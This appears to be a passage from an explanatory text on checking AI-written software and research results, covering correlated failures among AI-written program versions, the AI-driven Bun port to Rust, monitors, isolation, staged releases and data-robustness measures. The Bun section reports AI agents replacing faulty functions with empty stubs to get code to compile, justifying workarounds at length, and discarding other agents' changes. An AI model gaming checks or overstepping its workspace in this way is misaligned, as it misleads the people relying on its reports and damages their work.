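In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 AI models in five coding tools and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

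Writing the versions in different languages did little to make them fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs in which the versions used different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from one geometric test, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The test requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes *through* all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. Models from several companies made this mistake in all three languages.

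Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. A vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single version, and 68% of the groups never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with AI is useful even when the versions don't fail independently. But one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The results also fit a simple pattern in which 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Nearly a third of the groups contain at least two of those 18, and their votes would fail on all 419 inputs.

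### Do different models, languages or prompts help?

A test on one specification cannot show which kind of variety matters most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and formed groups from the rest. They then measured the improvement from voting as a fraction of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

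For groups of three, the results were as follows.

| What the group had in common or varied | Share of the gain when it was the same | Share of the gain when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Going from three versions to five raised the overall share only from 43% to 44%. The best pair of models reached 59% in groups of three. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone, which scored 98%. That model's most reliable pairing, with another strong model, scored 97%.

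Versions can also look more diverse than they are. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored its layout. Shared failures were also more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, where a backup would be most useful.

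These were mostly small or older models, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones of late 2026. The contest problems, however, had precise specifications and only one correct output for each input, which Nogueira and colleagues regard as a best case for independence. They expect more shared failures in ordinary software.

### The same wrong answer from different models

AI models also make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often.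 So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% in all. If the real figure is 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, and their similarity is

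(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues refined this older measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model is in each option. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI reviewer from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

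Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had *less* in common with other models, which appears to contradict this, but the studies measured different things. In the programming study, weaker models often shared simple faults, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them. A model can avoid simple mistakes and still choose the same tempting wrong answer as other models on a hard question.

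Polling many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The study attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, though giving weak models the same weight as the best one probably contributed too.

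### What a shared specification and shared tests leave in common

Even versions with no programming faults in common can agree on a wrong result if the specification they all implement is wrong. Knight and Leveson did not think this explained the faults their versions shared, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier team ran into ambiguities in it. In the AI experiment, some failures did come from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different results when the program rounds.

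One remedy is to write two specifications. In an earlier experiment that Knight and Leveson describe, researchers had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program. Another group used three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote all three, so the same misunderstanding could easily have appeared in each.

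Shared tests cause a similar problem. If an AI model revises each version until it passes the same tests, any remaining faults are ones those tests miss. More testing may not remove them either. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the shared failures. People who write tests may overlook the same awkward cases as people who write programs.

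### What margin a vote can claim

Three versions have a margin of two only when each mistake affects a single version. If one mistake makes two versions fail on the same input, the margin is one, because that mistake alone is enough to make the whole system fail. In a fault tree, the shared mistake would be a minimal cut set with one member.

A measured correlation shows how much extra versions improve reliability on average. In the 1986 experiment, randomly chosen groups of three failed about 6% as often as single versions, a 17-fold improvement. With the AI versions, the improvement was only about threefold. Neither figure applies to other programs, because each depends on how many of the task's inputs are hard for everyone.

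For a new program, the safest approach is to test the voting system as a whole. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000. The formula 3p² gives a failure rate of three in 100 million for the whole system, but only if the versions fail independently. If the system passes a million random tests without a failure, the Rule of Three supports a claim of at most three failures in a million, which is 100 times weaker. Without evidence of independence, supporting the lower rate would take 100 million tests.

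Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can show this by experiment for the most critical software. US aviation rules in effect allow a critical system on an airliner no more than one failure per billion hours. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, testers would have to run three versions and their vote for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

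## Containing a fault in AI-written code: the Bun port, monitors, isolation and staged release

When testing cannot show that a program almost never fails, engineers can assume that it will fail and limit the damage by adding parts that catch an error, isolate it from the rest of the system, or undo it. This approach, called *containment*, suits AI-written code because there is often too much of it for anyone to read. In May 2026, one engineer and a group of AI agents translated more than half a million lines of a widely used program in 11 days, too quickly for a person to have read all the new code.

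### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner now works for the company whose AI model translated the program.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he was tired of memory-management bugs. In the Zig language, programmers decide when to release each piece of memory. Releasing it too early or twice can crash the program, and never releasing it wastes memory. Rust releases most memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

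Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner had up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust as literally as possible. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. They tried this on three files before doing all 1,448. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

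His account describes five main checks on the new code.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Mismatched types, much misuse of memory | Functions that do nothing, misuse of memory shared with C libraries |
| Comparison with the Zig code | Cases that the translation dropped or changed | Lines that look alike but behave differently, bugs already in the Zig code |
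| Two AI reviewers for each change | Plausible code that compiles but is wrong | Mistakes that copies of one model all overlook |
| About 60,000 tests | Changes in behaviour that a test covers | Changes that no test covers |
| Use of a pre-release version | Failures in real projects | Failures in projects that nobody has tried |

At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents got rid of some by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

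The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection and then immediately freed the memory. The library finishes closing a moment later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Sumner wanted to eliminate this kind of bug, but it compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with memory.

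Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run the same tests on either version. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner made the Rust version Bun's main code on 14 May 2026, after every test passed on six platforms. He says that nobody deleted or skipped a test and that he confirmed the tests were running.

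### The mistakes that got through

By July 2026 the developers knew of 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and Sumner explains four of them.

In Zig, an instruction placed inside a check that some condition holds always runs. The similar check in Rust is included only in the debugging version of a program. One line that helped refresh web pages during development was inside such a check, so it worked for anyone debugging Bun but was missing from the version for users.

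The old code also ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain texts, but the new code crashed on it. A third regression came from a temporary number that nobody had replaced. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The fourth was only a display error that showed the name of a tool called oxfmt as "oxfmtr".

Suppose each regression came from one wrong line among the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. A random 5% of the lines would have contained, on average, about one of the 19 wrong lines. A reader would have needed to sample about 99.7% of the code to have a 95% chance of including all 19.

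Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version were a poor reason to trust a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Sumner's figures partly support this. He lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and the tests had presumably missed them. Sumner also says that the team constantly fuzzed the Zig version (ran it on random inputs) before the port, but Kelley says that the team told his colleagues it did no fuzzing at all.

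During the port, however, the tests only had to show that Bun's behaviour had not changed, and a large set of tests is useful for that even if the old behaviour was sometimes wrong. Sumner relied more on Rust than on the tests to reduce memory bugs. In one of his comparisons, after bundling the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB.

### A simple controller that takes over

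Most of these checks look for a fault before users run the program. Other designs let a faulty program run but prevent it from doing harm.

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller normally operates a machine and a much simpler one serves as a backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before it's too late for that controller to keep the machine safe. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that used the older control laws of the 747.

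Aviation engineers call the general method *run-time assurance*. F-16 fighters, for instance, have a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, rolls it upright and pulls it up. The system has saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

Suppose an AI-written program navigates a drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second, and a simple program can brake it at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from top speed takes

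10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the drone can travel one metre between measurements. If the monitor applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 11 metres, the drone will stop before hitting a fixed obstacle, however many lines of the navigation program are wrong. But the monitor does not ensure that the drone delivers a parcel to the right address.

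The monitor's weak point is its assumption about braking. If a tailwind reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop and may hit the obstacle. Someone reading the monitor's code would not find this mistake, just as someone reading Ariane 5's code could not tell how fast the rocket would travel sideways.

The table counts how many faults it takes to cause a collision in this design.

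| Where the faults are | Faults needed |
|---|---|
| Navigation program and monitor | 2 |
| Navigation program and braking program | 2 |
| A distance sensor that all three programs share | 1 |

The design has a margin of one because the navigation program and the monitor share a sensor, and a reading that is too high can make both of them err. Giving the monitor its own sensor raises the margin to two.

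But if nobody has read the navigation program, engineers should assume that it already contains a fault. One more fault, in the monitor or the braking program, is then enough to cause a collision, so those two programs need a full check. If the navigation program has 100,000 lines and the other two have 1,000 between them, reading all 1,000 still takes only about a hundredth of the work of reading the 95,000 navigation lines that a 5% risk limit would require at a margin of one.

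The method works only when the machine has a safe state that a simple program can reach, such as a drone hovering in place. A payroll program has no such state, because stopping it leaves people unpaid.

### Running a second version when a test fails

For a program that calculates an answer, engineers can use a *recovery block*, which Brian Randell and colleagues at Newcastle University developed in the 1970s. It works like this:

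1. Save the data as it is now.
2. Run the main version of the program.
3. Apply an *acceptance test* to the result.
4. If the result fails, restore the saved data and run a second version.

Unlike voting among versions, this method runs the second version only when the first one fails the test. But it catches only the errors that the test detects. If a program asked to sort 3, 1 and 2 returned 1, 1 and 1, a test that checked only the order would accept the result. The test also has to check that no number has been lost or added. Few programs have a test as fast and thorough as Freivalds's check of a matrix product.

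Bun 1.4.1, released in September 2026, had a bug that sometimes gave two variables the same name when Bun bundled a program. Programs that used the Elysia web framework would not load. According to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2, the same bug could also produce programs that ran but calculated wrong values. An acceptance test that only checked whether the bundled program loaded would have caught the Elysia failure but missed the wrong values.

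Restoring saved data also cannot undo what has already left the computer, such as a payment or an email.

### Memory-safe languages and their unsafe parts

A *memory-safe* language such as Rust prevents part of a program from reading or overwriting memory it should not touch. The compiler rejects many such errors, and runtime checks stop the program when it tries to go past the end of a list. The shortage of filename space in Bun exposed an old mistake of this kind. The Zig version for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list, whereas the Rust version stopped.

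Stopping is usually better than corrupting data, but it can also be dangerous. Ariane 5 was lost because its guidance units shut down after an error they could have ignored.

Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as *unsafe*, which turns off some of the compiler's protection. Bun needs such blocks to work with libraries in C and C++. Sumner reports that in July these blocks contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. In principle, someone looking for memory errors in the Rust code can concentrate on those lines.

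Functions outside the marked blocks can still expose the code that calls them to memory errors. The blogger wiggels-dev (2026) reports that the day after Sumner merged the port, someone filed a complaint that code not marked unsafe in the new version could misuse memory. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) identifies a function that could leave a reference to memory the program had already released. The compiler treated the function as safe, so it did not warn programmers who used it. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe.

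Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors while Rust code runs, can reveal such problems. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can detect errors only in the runs it examines, so a clean result does not prove that the code is sound. Sumner says Bun's developers now use Miri on a growing part of their code.

Rust's memory safety does not prevent other kinds of bugs. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* quotes Sumner as saying that Rust will not catch memory leaks caused by holding on to data for too long. Rust also doesn't catch errors caused by JavaScript code calling back into Bun at an awkward moment.

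### Isolation with limited privileges

*Isolation* protects the rest of the system from a faulty program, whatever language it is written in. The operating system runs the program separately and gives it only the privileges it needs. For example, a program that converts photos can receive an image and return another without access to the internet or other files. If it crashes, the system can restart it.

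Isolation doesn't make the program's output correct. According to Bun's release notes, Bun on a Mac turned some images it could not read into black ones until version 1.4.1. An isolated converter could have made the same error without breaking any of the rules that isolation imposes.

The Bun port also shows that isolation can leave a resource unrestricted. At first, the AI agents shared copies of the code, and some disrupted the others' work by running commands that set aside or discarded recent changes. Sumner told them not to use those commands. When the agents began running Bun's tests, which can start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data, he decided that instructions were not enough and had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still crashed several times because it ran out of disk space.

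### Releasing to a few machines first

In a *staged release*, developers give a new version to a small group of users, watch for problems, and release it to everyone only if they find none. If something goes wrong, they return to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*.

A staged release samples machines instead of lines of code. By the Rule of Three, a random group of 1,000 machines will probably reveal any fault that affects at least 0.3% of them. A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected, but it would affect only about 850 of 8.5 million machines.

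The calculation assumes that the group resembles everyone else and that the fault appears while the developers are still watching. The release of the new Bun only partly met the first condition. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the Rust version on 17 June 2026. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. Willison (2026) examined his own copy in July and found the names of 563 Rust files, which convinced him that the new version was running on millions of machines. But those machines were all running Claude Code, so they exercised only the parts of Bun that it uses.

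Other users also tried the pre-release Rust version. Prisma, which sells database and hosting services, had found a memory leak in the Zig version and ran the same test script on both. Its engineer Alexey Orlenko told Sumner's team that the Rust version had handled the company's earlier failures perfectly.

Bun's first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August 2026. Two weeks later, the notes for version 1.4.1 listed 15 fixes for regressions in it. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had timed out too early, and some Macs could not find addresses on a private network. The port may not have caused all of these regressions, because the release also added many new features (*Bun 1.4*, 2026) and the notes for 1.4.1 do not give the cause of each one.

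Version 1.4.1 introduced two more regressions, the naming bug that affected Elysia and a memory leak. Bun's developers released fixes for both the next day. A quick fix limits the harm from a fault that users notice, but a user whose program silently produced a wrong number may not have noticed.

### One update on 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped the staged release for one kind of update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of an attack. These updates were small files describing new signs to look for, and the company sent them out regularly. On 19 July 2024, one of them crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

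CrowdStrike explained the fault in an August 2024 analysis. The description of one kind of rule allowed for 21 input values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software never had to read it. The July update needed that value, so the software tried to read it even though it was not there.

Several safeguards should have prevented the crash, but they were missing or had the same blind spot:

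- The program that checked new files also expected 21 values, so it approved the faulty one.
- The tests had accepted anything as the 21st value, as the earlier rules had.
- The software on customers' machines did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list.
- The software ran in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure stopped the whole machine. An ordinary program would have crashed alone.
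- CrowdStrike tested new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent these files to all customers at once.

The file checker and the tests both failed to detect the same missing value, so an engineer who counted them as separate safeguards would have overestimated the protection they gave. Sending the file to 1,000 machines first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because it crashed nearly every machine that loaded the file.

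The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines kept crashing at startup before they could receive the correction. Administrators had to start them in a special mode, often one by one, and delete the file.

CrowdStrike then added two checks on the number of values, one when it builds the software and one while the software runs. It corrected the file checker and tested a wider range of rules. It also began releasing these files in stages, gave customers more control over when to receive them, and hired two outside companies to review its code. Falcon still ran in the kernel after these changes, so another fault there could still stop a machine, but it should reach far fewer machines before somebody notices.

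### What still needs a full check

Containment requires a full check of the safeguards around an AI-written program instead of the program itself. These safeguards are meant for accidental faults, since somebody who adds a fault on purpose may place it where it defeats several of them at once.

Engineers need to check all of a monitor's code and assumptions. For the drone, that means measuring how well it brakes in wind and rain. They should also give the navigation program bad commands on purpose to see whether the monitor takes over in time, because a monitor that has not had to act for months may have stopped working without anyone noticing. If the monitor is short enough, they can also prove its code correct in a proof assistant.

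An isolation boundary needs a complete list of what the program can reach, including files, network connections, memory, processor time and disk space. A random sample of the list cannot reveal a missing entry, such as disk space, which had no limit during the Bun port. For memory errors in Bun's Rust code, the boundary consists of the unsafe blocks and the functions that use them. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about 135 hours to read the 27,000 lines in those blocks, compared with 3,900 hours for all the Rust code.

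Developers need to test a rollback on a machine where the new version crashes at startup, since that is when they are most likely to need it. They also need to test it after the new version has changed data. Before version 1.4.1, Bun could write corrupted entries into a project's settings file when a user switched from pnpm, another package manager. Reinstalling an older version of Bun would not have repaired the file, so the user would have needed a copy of it from before the switch.

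## Empirical findings: how many data points it takes to reverse a result

A drug trial or a household survey rarely depends on one observation the way a proof depends on one step. Thousands of data points each move the result a little, and a few bad ones usually don't change the conclusion. Statisticians can estimate how many it would take to reverse the conclusion, which nobody can do for most proofs.

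### Finding the observations that matter most

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few observations someone would have to remove to change a study's conclusion. Trying every possible set is impractical even for a small study. A study with 400 observations has more than a billion sets of four, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

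Instead, they estimate each observation's *influence*, which is how fast the result changes as that observation counts for slightly less. The search then takes four steps:

1. Run the analysis once and calculate the influence of every observation.
2. Sort the observations by influence.
3. Start with the one that supports the conclusion most and add up influences until the total is large enough to reverse it.
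4. Remove those observations and run the analysis again to confirm the reversal.

Suppose that ten households received loans, and that their weekly profits then changed by these amounts in dollars:

9, 8, 5, 3, 2, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5.

The average is 1.2, so profits seem to have risen. For an average, an observation's influence is its distance from the average divided by the number of observations. Removing the 9 should therefore lower the average by about (9 − 1.2) / 10 = 0.78, and removing the 8 should lower it by about 0.68. Removing the 9 alone is not enough to make the average negative, but removing both should lower it by about 1.46, which is more than 1.2. By this estimate, the rise becomes a fall without these two households.

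The actual average is 0.33 without the 9 and −0.63 without both. The estimates were a little off because removing a household also changes the number to divide by, but they were accurate enough to identify the right two. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to data on gene activity, notes that the approximation works best for small sets, which are the ones worth worrying about.

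If the possible error is including households that don't belong in the data, it takes two of the ten to reverse the result. A wrong number can do more damage. If the 9 should have been −9, the true average is −0.6, and a single wrong entry has reversed the result. When entries have no size limit, one wrong entry can move an average to any value. Broderick and colleagues measure only the effect of removing observations.

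This search gives only an upper bound on the margin, and an auditor also needs a lower bound. If removing 100 observations reverses a result, the margin is at most 100, but the approximation may have missed a smaller set. That cannot happen with a plain average, because removing the largest numbers always lowers the average the most. For more complicated analyses, Broderick and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation's error but do not expect the limit to be tight enough for practical use.

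### One household in 16,561

A trial in Mexico gave some communities better access to microcredit, meaning small loans for poor people. Access seemed to lower households' business profits by $4.55 every two weeks. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, was $5.88, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Removing one household out of 16,561 changed the estimate from a loss to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 produced an estimated gain of $7.03 that was *statistically significant*, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 5% of the time.

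Removing the single household did not overturn the trial's conclusion, because the researchers had found no significant effect and there was still none without that household. Removing a different set of 14 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, did overturn it by producing a significant loss.

Other results in the same paper were much more robust. Progresa, a Mexican programme, gave cash to poor households, and researchers measured how much more those households consumed, as well as a smaller effect on better-off neighbours, who received nothing. Oregon used a lottery to decide who could join Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and researchers later asked people about their health. The last column of the table is explained below.

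| Result | Observations | Removals that change the sign | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | 16,561 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.006 |
| Medicaid in Oregon, days in good health | About 22,000 | 74 (0.34%) | 0.016 |
| Progresa, consumption of better-off neighbours | About 4,300 | 30 (0.70%) | 0.035 |
| Progresa, consumption of poor households | About 10,500 | 697 (6.6%) | 0.074 |

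The effect on poor households stayed significant until 435 of them were removed, but the effect on their neighbours lost significance after only three removals. The researchers had already excluded households with extremely high consumption, so excluding extreme values does not guarantee that a result will stay significant when a few more data points are removed.

### Why a large sample can have a small margin

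The two largest studies in the table have the two smallest margins. A study's margin depends less on its size than on how large the effect is compared with the differences between individual observations.

Broderick and colleagues call the change in an estimate that would reverse the conclusion the *signal*. If the conclusion is that an effect is positive, the signal is the size of the estimate. The *noise* is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. For a plain average, this is roughly the standard deviation, or the typical distance of an observation from the average. Each ratio in the table is the signal divided by the noise, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

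In the example of ten households, the signal is 1.2 and the noise is about 4.7, so the ratio is about 0.25. If all ten changes had instead been between 0.4 and 2, with the same average, the ratio would have been about 2.4. Removing households could not then reverse the result, because every household would have gained.

A larger sample shrinks the standard error, so even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough data, but it does not shrink the noise. Doubling the sample roughly doubles the number of observations that support the result, but it also doubles the number that can be removed by dropping 1% of the sample. If the observations' influences on the result follow a bell curve, removing the 1% that support it most reverses any result with a ratio of effect to noise below about 0.027, whatever the sample size.

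| Observations | Ratio needed for statistical significance | Ratio needed to keep the sign without any 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

A result with a ratio of 0.01 from a million observations is ten standard errors from zero, which practically rules out chance as an explanation. Yet removing about 3,300 well-chosen observations, or 0.33%, would reverse it. The number of removals needed grows with the sample but the share does not, and the share determines how many records an auditor has to check, as in an election.

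A finding can be correct even if removing certain observations would reverse it. If 3,300 observations had gone missing at random, the result would barely have changed. The reversal matters when data may be missing for a reason related to the result, for instance if the people who refused to answer a survey were the ones the programme had failed. Broderick and colleagues advise against throwing out results with small margins, but they would be more cautious about applying them to other places and people.

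### The fragility index

Many medical trials record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. A wrong record can change the count by only one, so the margin for wrong records is easy to calculate. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) call this margin the *fragility index* in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. They change patients in the group with fewer events from "no event" to "event", one at a time, and count the changes until the result is no longer statistically significant.

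They illustrate it with two invented trials. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. A rough calculation gives the larger trial's index.

| | Smaller trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 100 | 4,000 |
| Heart attacks with the drug | 1 | 200 |
| Heart attacks with a placebo | 9 | 250 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
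| p-value after one more heart attack with the drug | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Fragility index | 1 | About 9 |

Walsh and colleagues then calculated the index for 399 trials that had reported a significant result in five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Forty had an index of zero because their results were not significant when the researchers applied their standard test to the final counts. Holek, Bdair and colleagues combined earlier reviews of trials in many fields and found an average index of 4.

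In 53% of the trials that clearly reported dropouts, more patients dropped out than would have needed a different outcome to remove the result's statistical significance. One trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks had 2,316 patients and found 24% fewer deaths, but its fragility index was 1, meaning that a different outcome for one patient would have removed the significance. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit from magnesium.

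A result that loses significance can still be correct, however. With two heart attacks among patients on the drug and nine among those not on it, the smaller trial's drug would still have prevented 78% of heart attacks. The 5% threshold is also only a convention.

### What the index adds to the p-value

*Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022), an editorial that its author could not place in a medical journal, argues that the index is merely the p-value in another form. The figures from Walsh and colleagues largely support this. The median index was 3 for trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026), which defends such measures, points out that requiring a high index amounts to using a stricter test of significance.

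The editorial is right that the index adds no evidence for a treatment beyond the p-value, since both come from the same four counts. But someone checking records needs to know how many would have to be wrong to reverse the result, and the p-value alone doesn't give that number. The two invented trials have the same p-value, yet one can withstand about nine times as many errors as the other.

Suppose an AI model extracted each outcome from the patients' files, and an auditor checks a random sample of these outcomes against the files. At a risk limit of 5%, and with no errors found, the auditor would have to check 190 of the 200 files in the smaller trial and about 2,260 of the 8,000 in the larger one. Overturning the weaker claim that fewer patients in the drug group had heart attacks would take 50 wrong outcomes in the larger trial, so checking about 465 of its files is enough.

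A small index may depend on changing the outcomes of an unusual kind of patient. Alexander and colleagues analyse a study of 1,629 smokers in which those who had quit were more likely to die in the following years. The p-value was 0.01 and the index was 6, but the six changed outcomes all had to belong to people who had quit and then died, only 6% of the participants. If you chose people at random, you would need 21 before it was more likely than not that changing some of their outcomes could remove the significance. An auditor who suspects systematic errors should still plan for six, since such errors could all affect the same kind of patient.

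The smoking result was much more vulnerable to an omission in the analysis than to errors in the data. When Alexander and colleagues allowed for how many years each person had smoked, the p-value rose to 0.41 and the apparent danger of quitting was no longer significant. Leaving out that one line of the analysis would have produced a misleading conclusion even if every recorded outcome was correct.

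### Extra rows in the DebunkBot data

In September 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in the journal *Science* that conversations with an AI chatbot called DebunkBot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, a warning to readers while a journal looks into possible problems.

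According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the three told the journal that their code did not screen participants the way the paper said, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the published data. They corrected the code and reran it on the raw data. They say the new results match the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size. *Science* had not finished evaluating this when it published the notice.

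Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

If the reanalysis holds up, the finding was strong enough to survive the inclusion of rows that should not have been there. But the fault was in code that handled the whole dataset, so the damage could have been worse. An auditor who checked a random sample of the conversations might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

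### Two swapped columns and five papers

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of a protein called MsbA, which it had worked out using X-rays. In September 2006 a paper by Swiss researchers cast serious doubt on that structure.

Chang found that a data-analysis program written in his laboratory had swapped two columns of data. This inverted the map his group had used to derive the protein's shape, according to the *Science* news report excerpted in *Science關於Scripps撤論文的報導節錄*. The group had used the program for other proteins too. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from *Science* in *Retraction*, and Gawrylewski reported in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that two more retractions would follow in other journals. The five papers covered more than five years of work.

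The example of the ten households shows how a swap can do this. Each number is a household's profit after the loan minus its profit before it. If a program swapped the two columns, every change would have the wrong sign and the average would be −1.2. The figures the households reported would still be correct, so an auditor could check all of them against the households' accounts and find no mistake. However many data points it would take to reverse the result, one wrong step in the program would be enough.

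Other scientists' results conflicted with Chang's structures, but the error still went unnoticed for years. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who said that some scientists could not publish their findings because they seemed to contradict the structures. He knew of at least one who had lost a grant for that reason. Conflicting results make an error easier to find only if people are willing to doubt the published result.

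A fault like this is in one respect easier to find than a wrong step in a proof, because it affects every record. Following one household's figures by hand from the raw accounts to the final table would reveal the swapped columns, but only if the person checking knows what the right answer looks like. This check would miss a fault that affects only rare records, or one in the last calculation, which combines all the records.

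### What to sample in an AI-written research report

An AI-written research report may therefore have a wide margin over its observations and a margin of one over whatever all the observations pass through. The sensible division is to sample the observations and check the shared steps in full. If a model wrote up the larger of the two invented trials from 8,000 patient files, the work would divide like this:

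| Part of the report | What one error can do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's outcome | Very little, since 50 have to be wrong to remove the difference | Compare a random sample with the files |
| The code that assigns patients to groups | Swap drug and placebo, so that the drug appears to cause heart attacks | Read all of it and follow a few patients through by hand |
| The definition of a heart attack | Leave out people who died before reaching hospital | Read it in full |
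| The step from the numbers to the conclusion | Credit the drug when doctors had given it to healthier patients | Read it in full |

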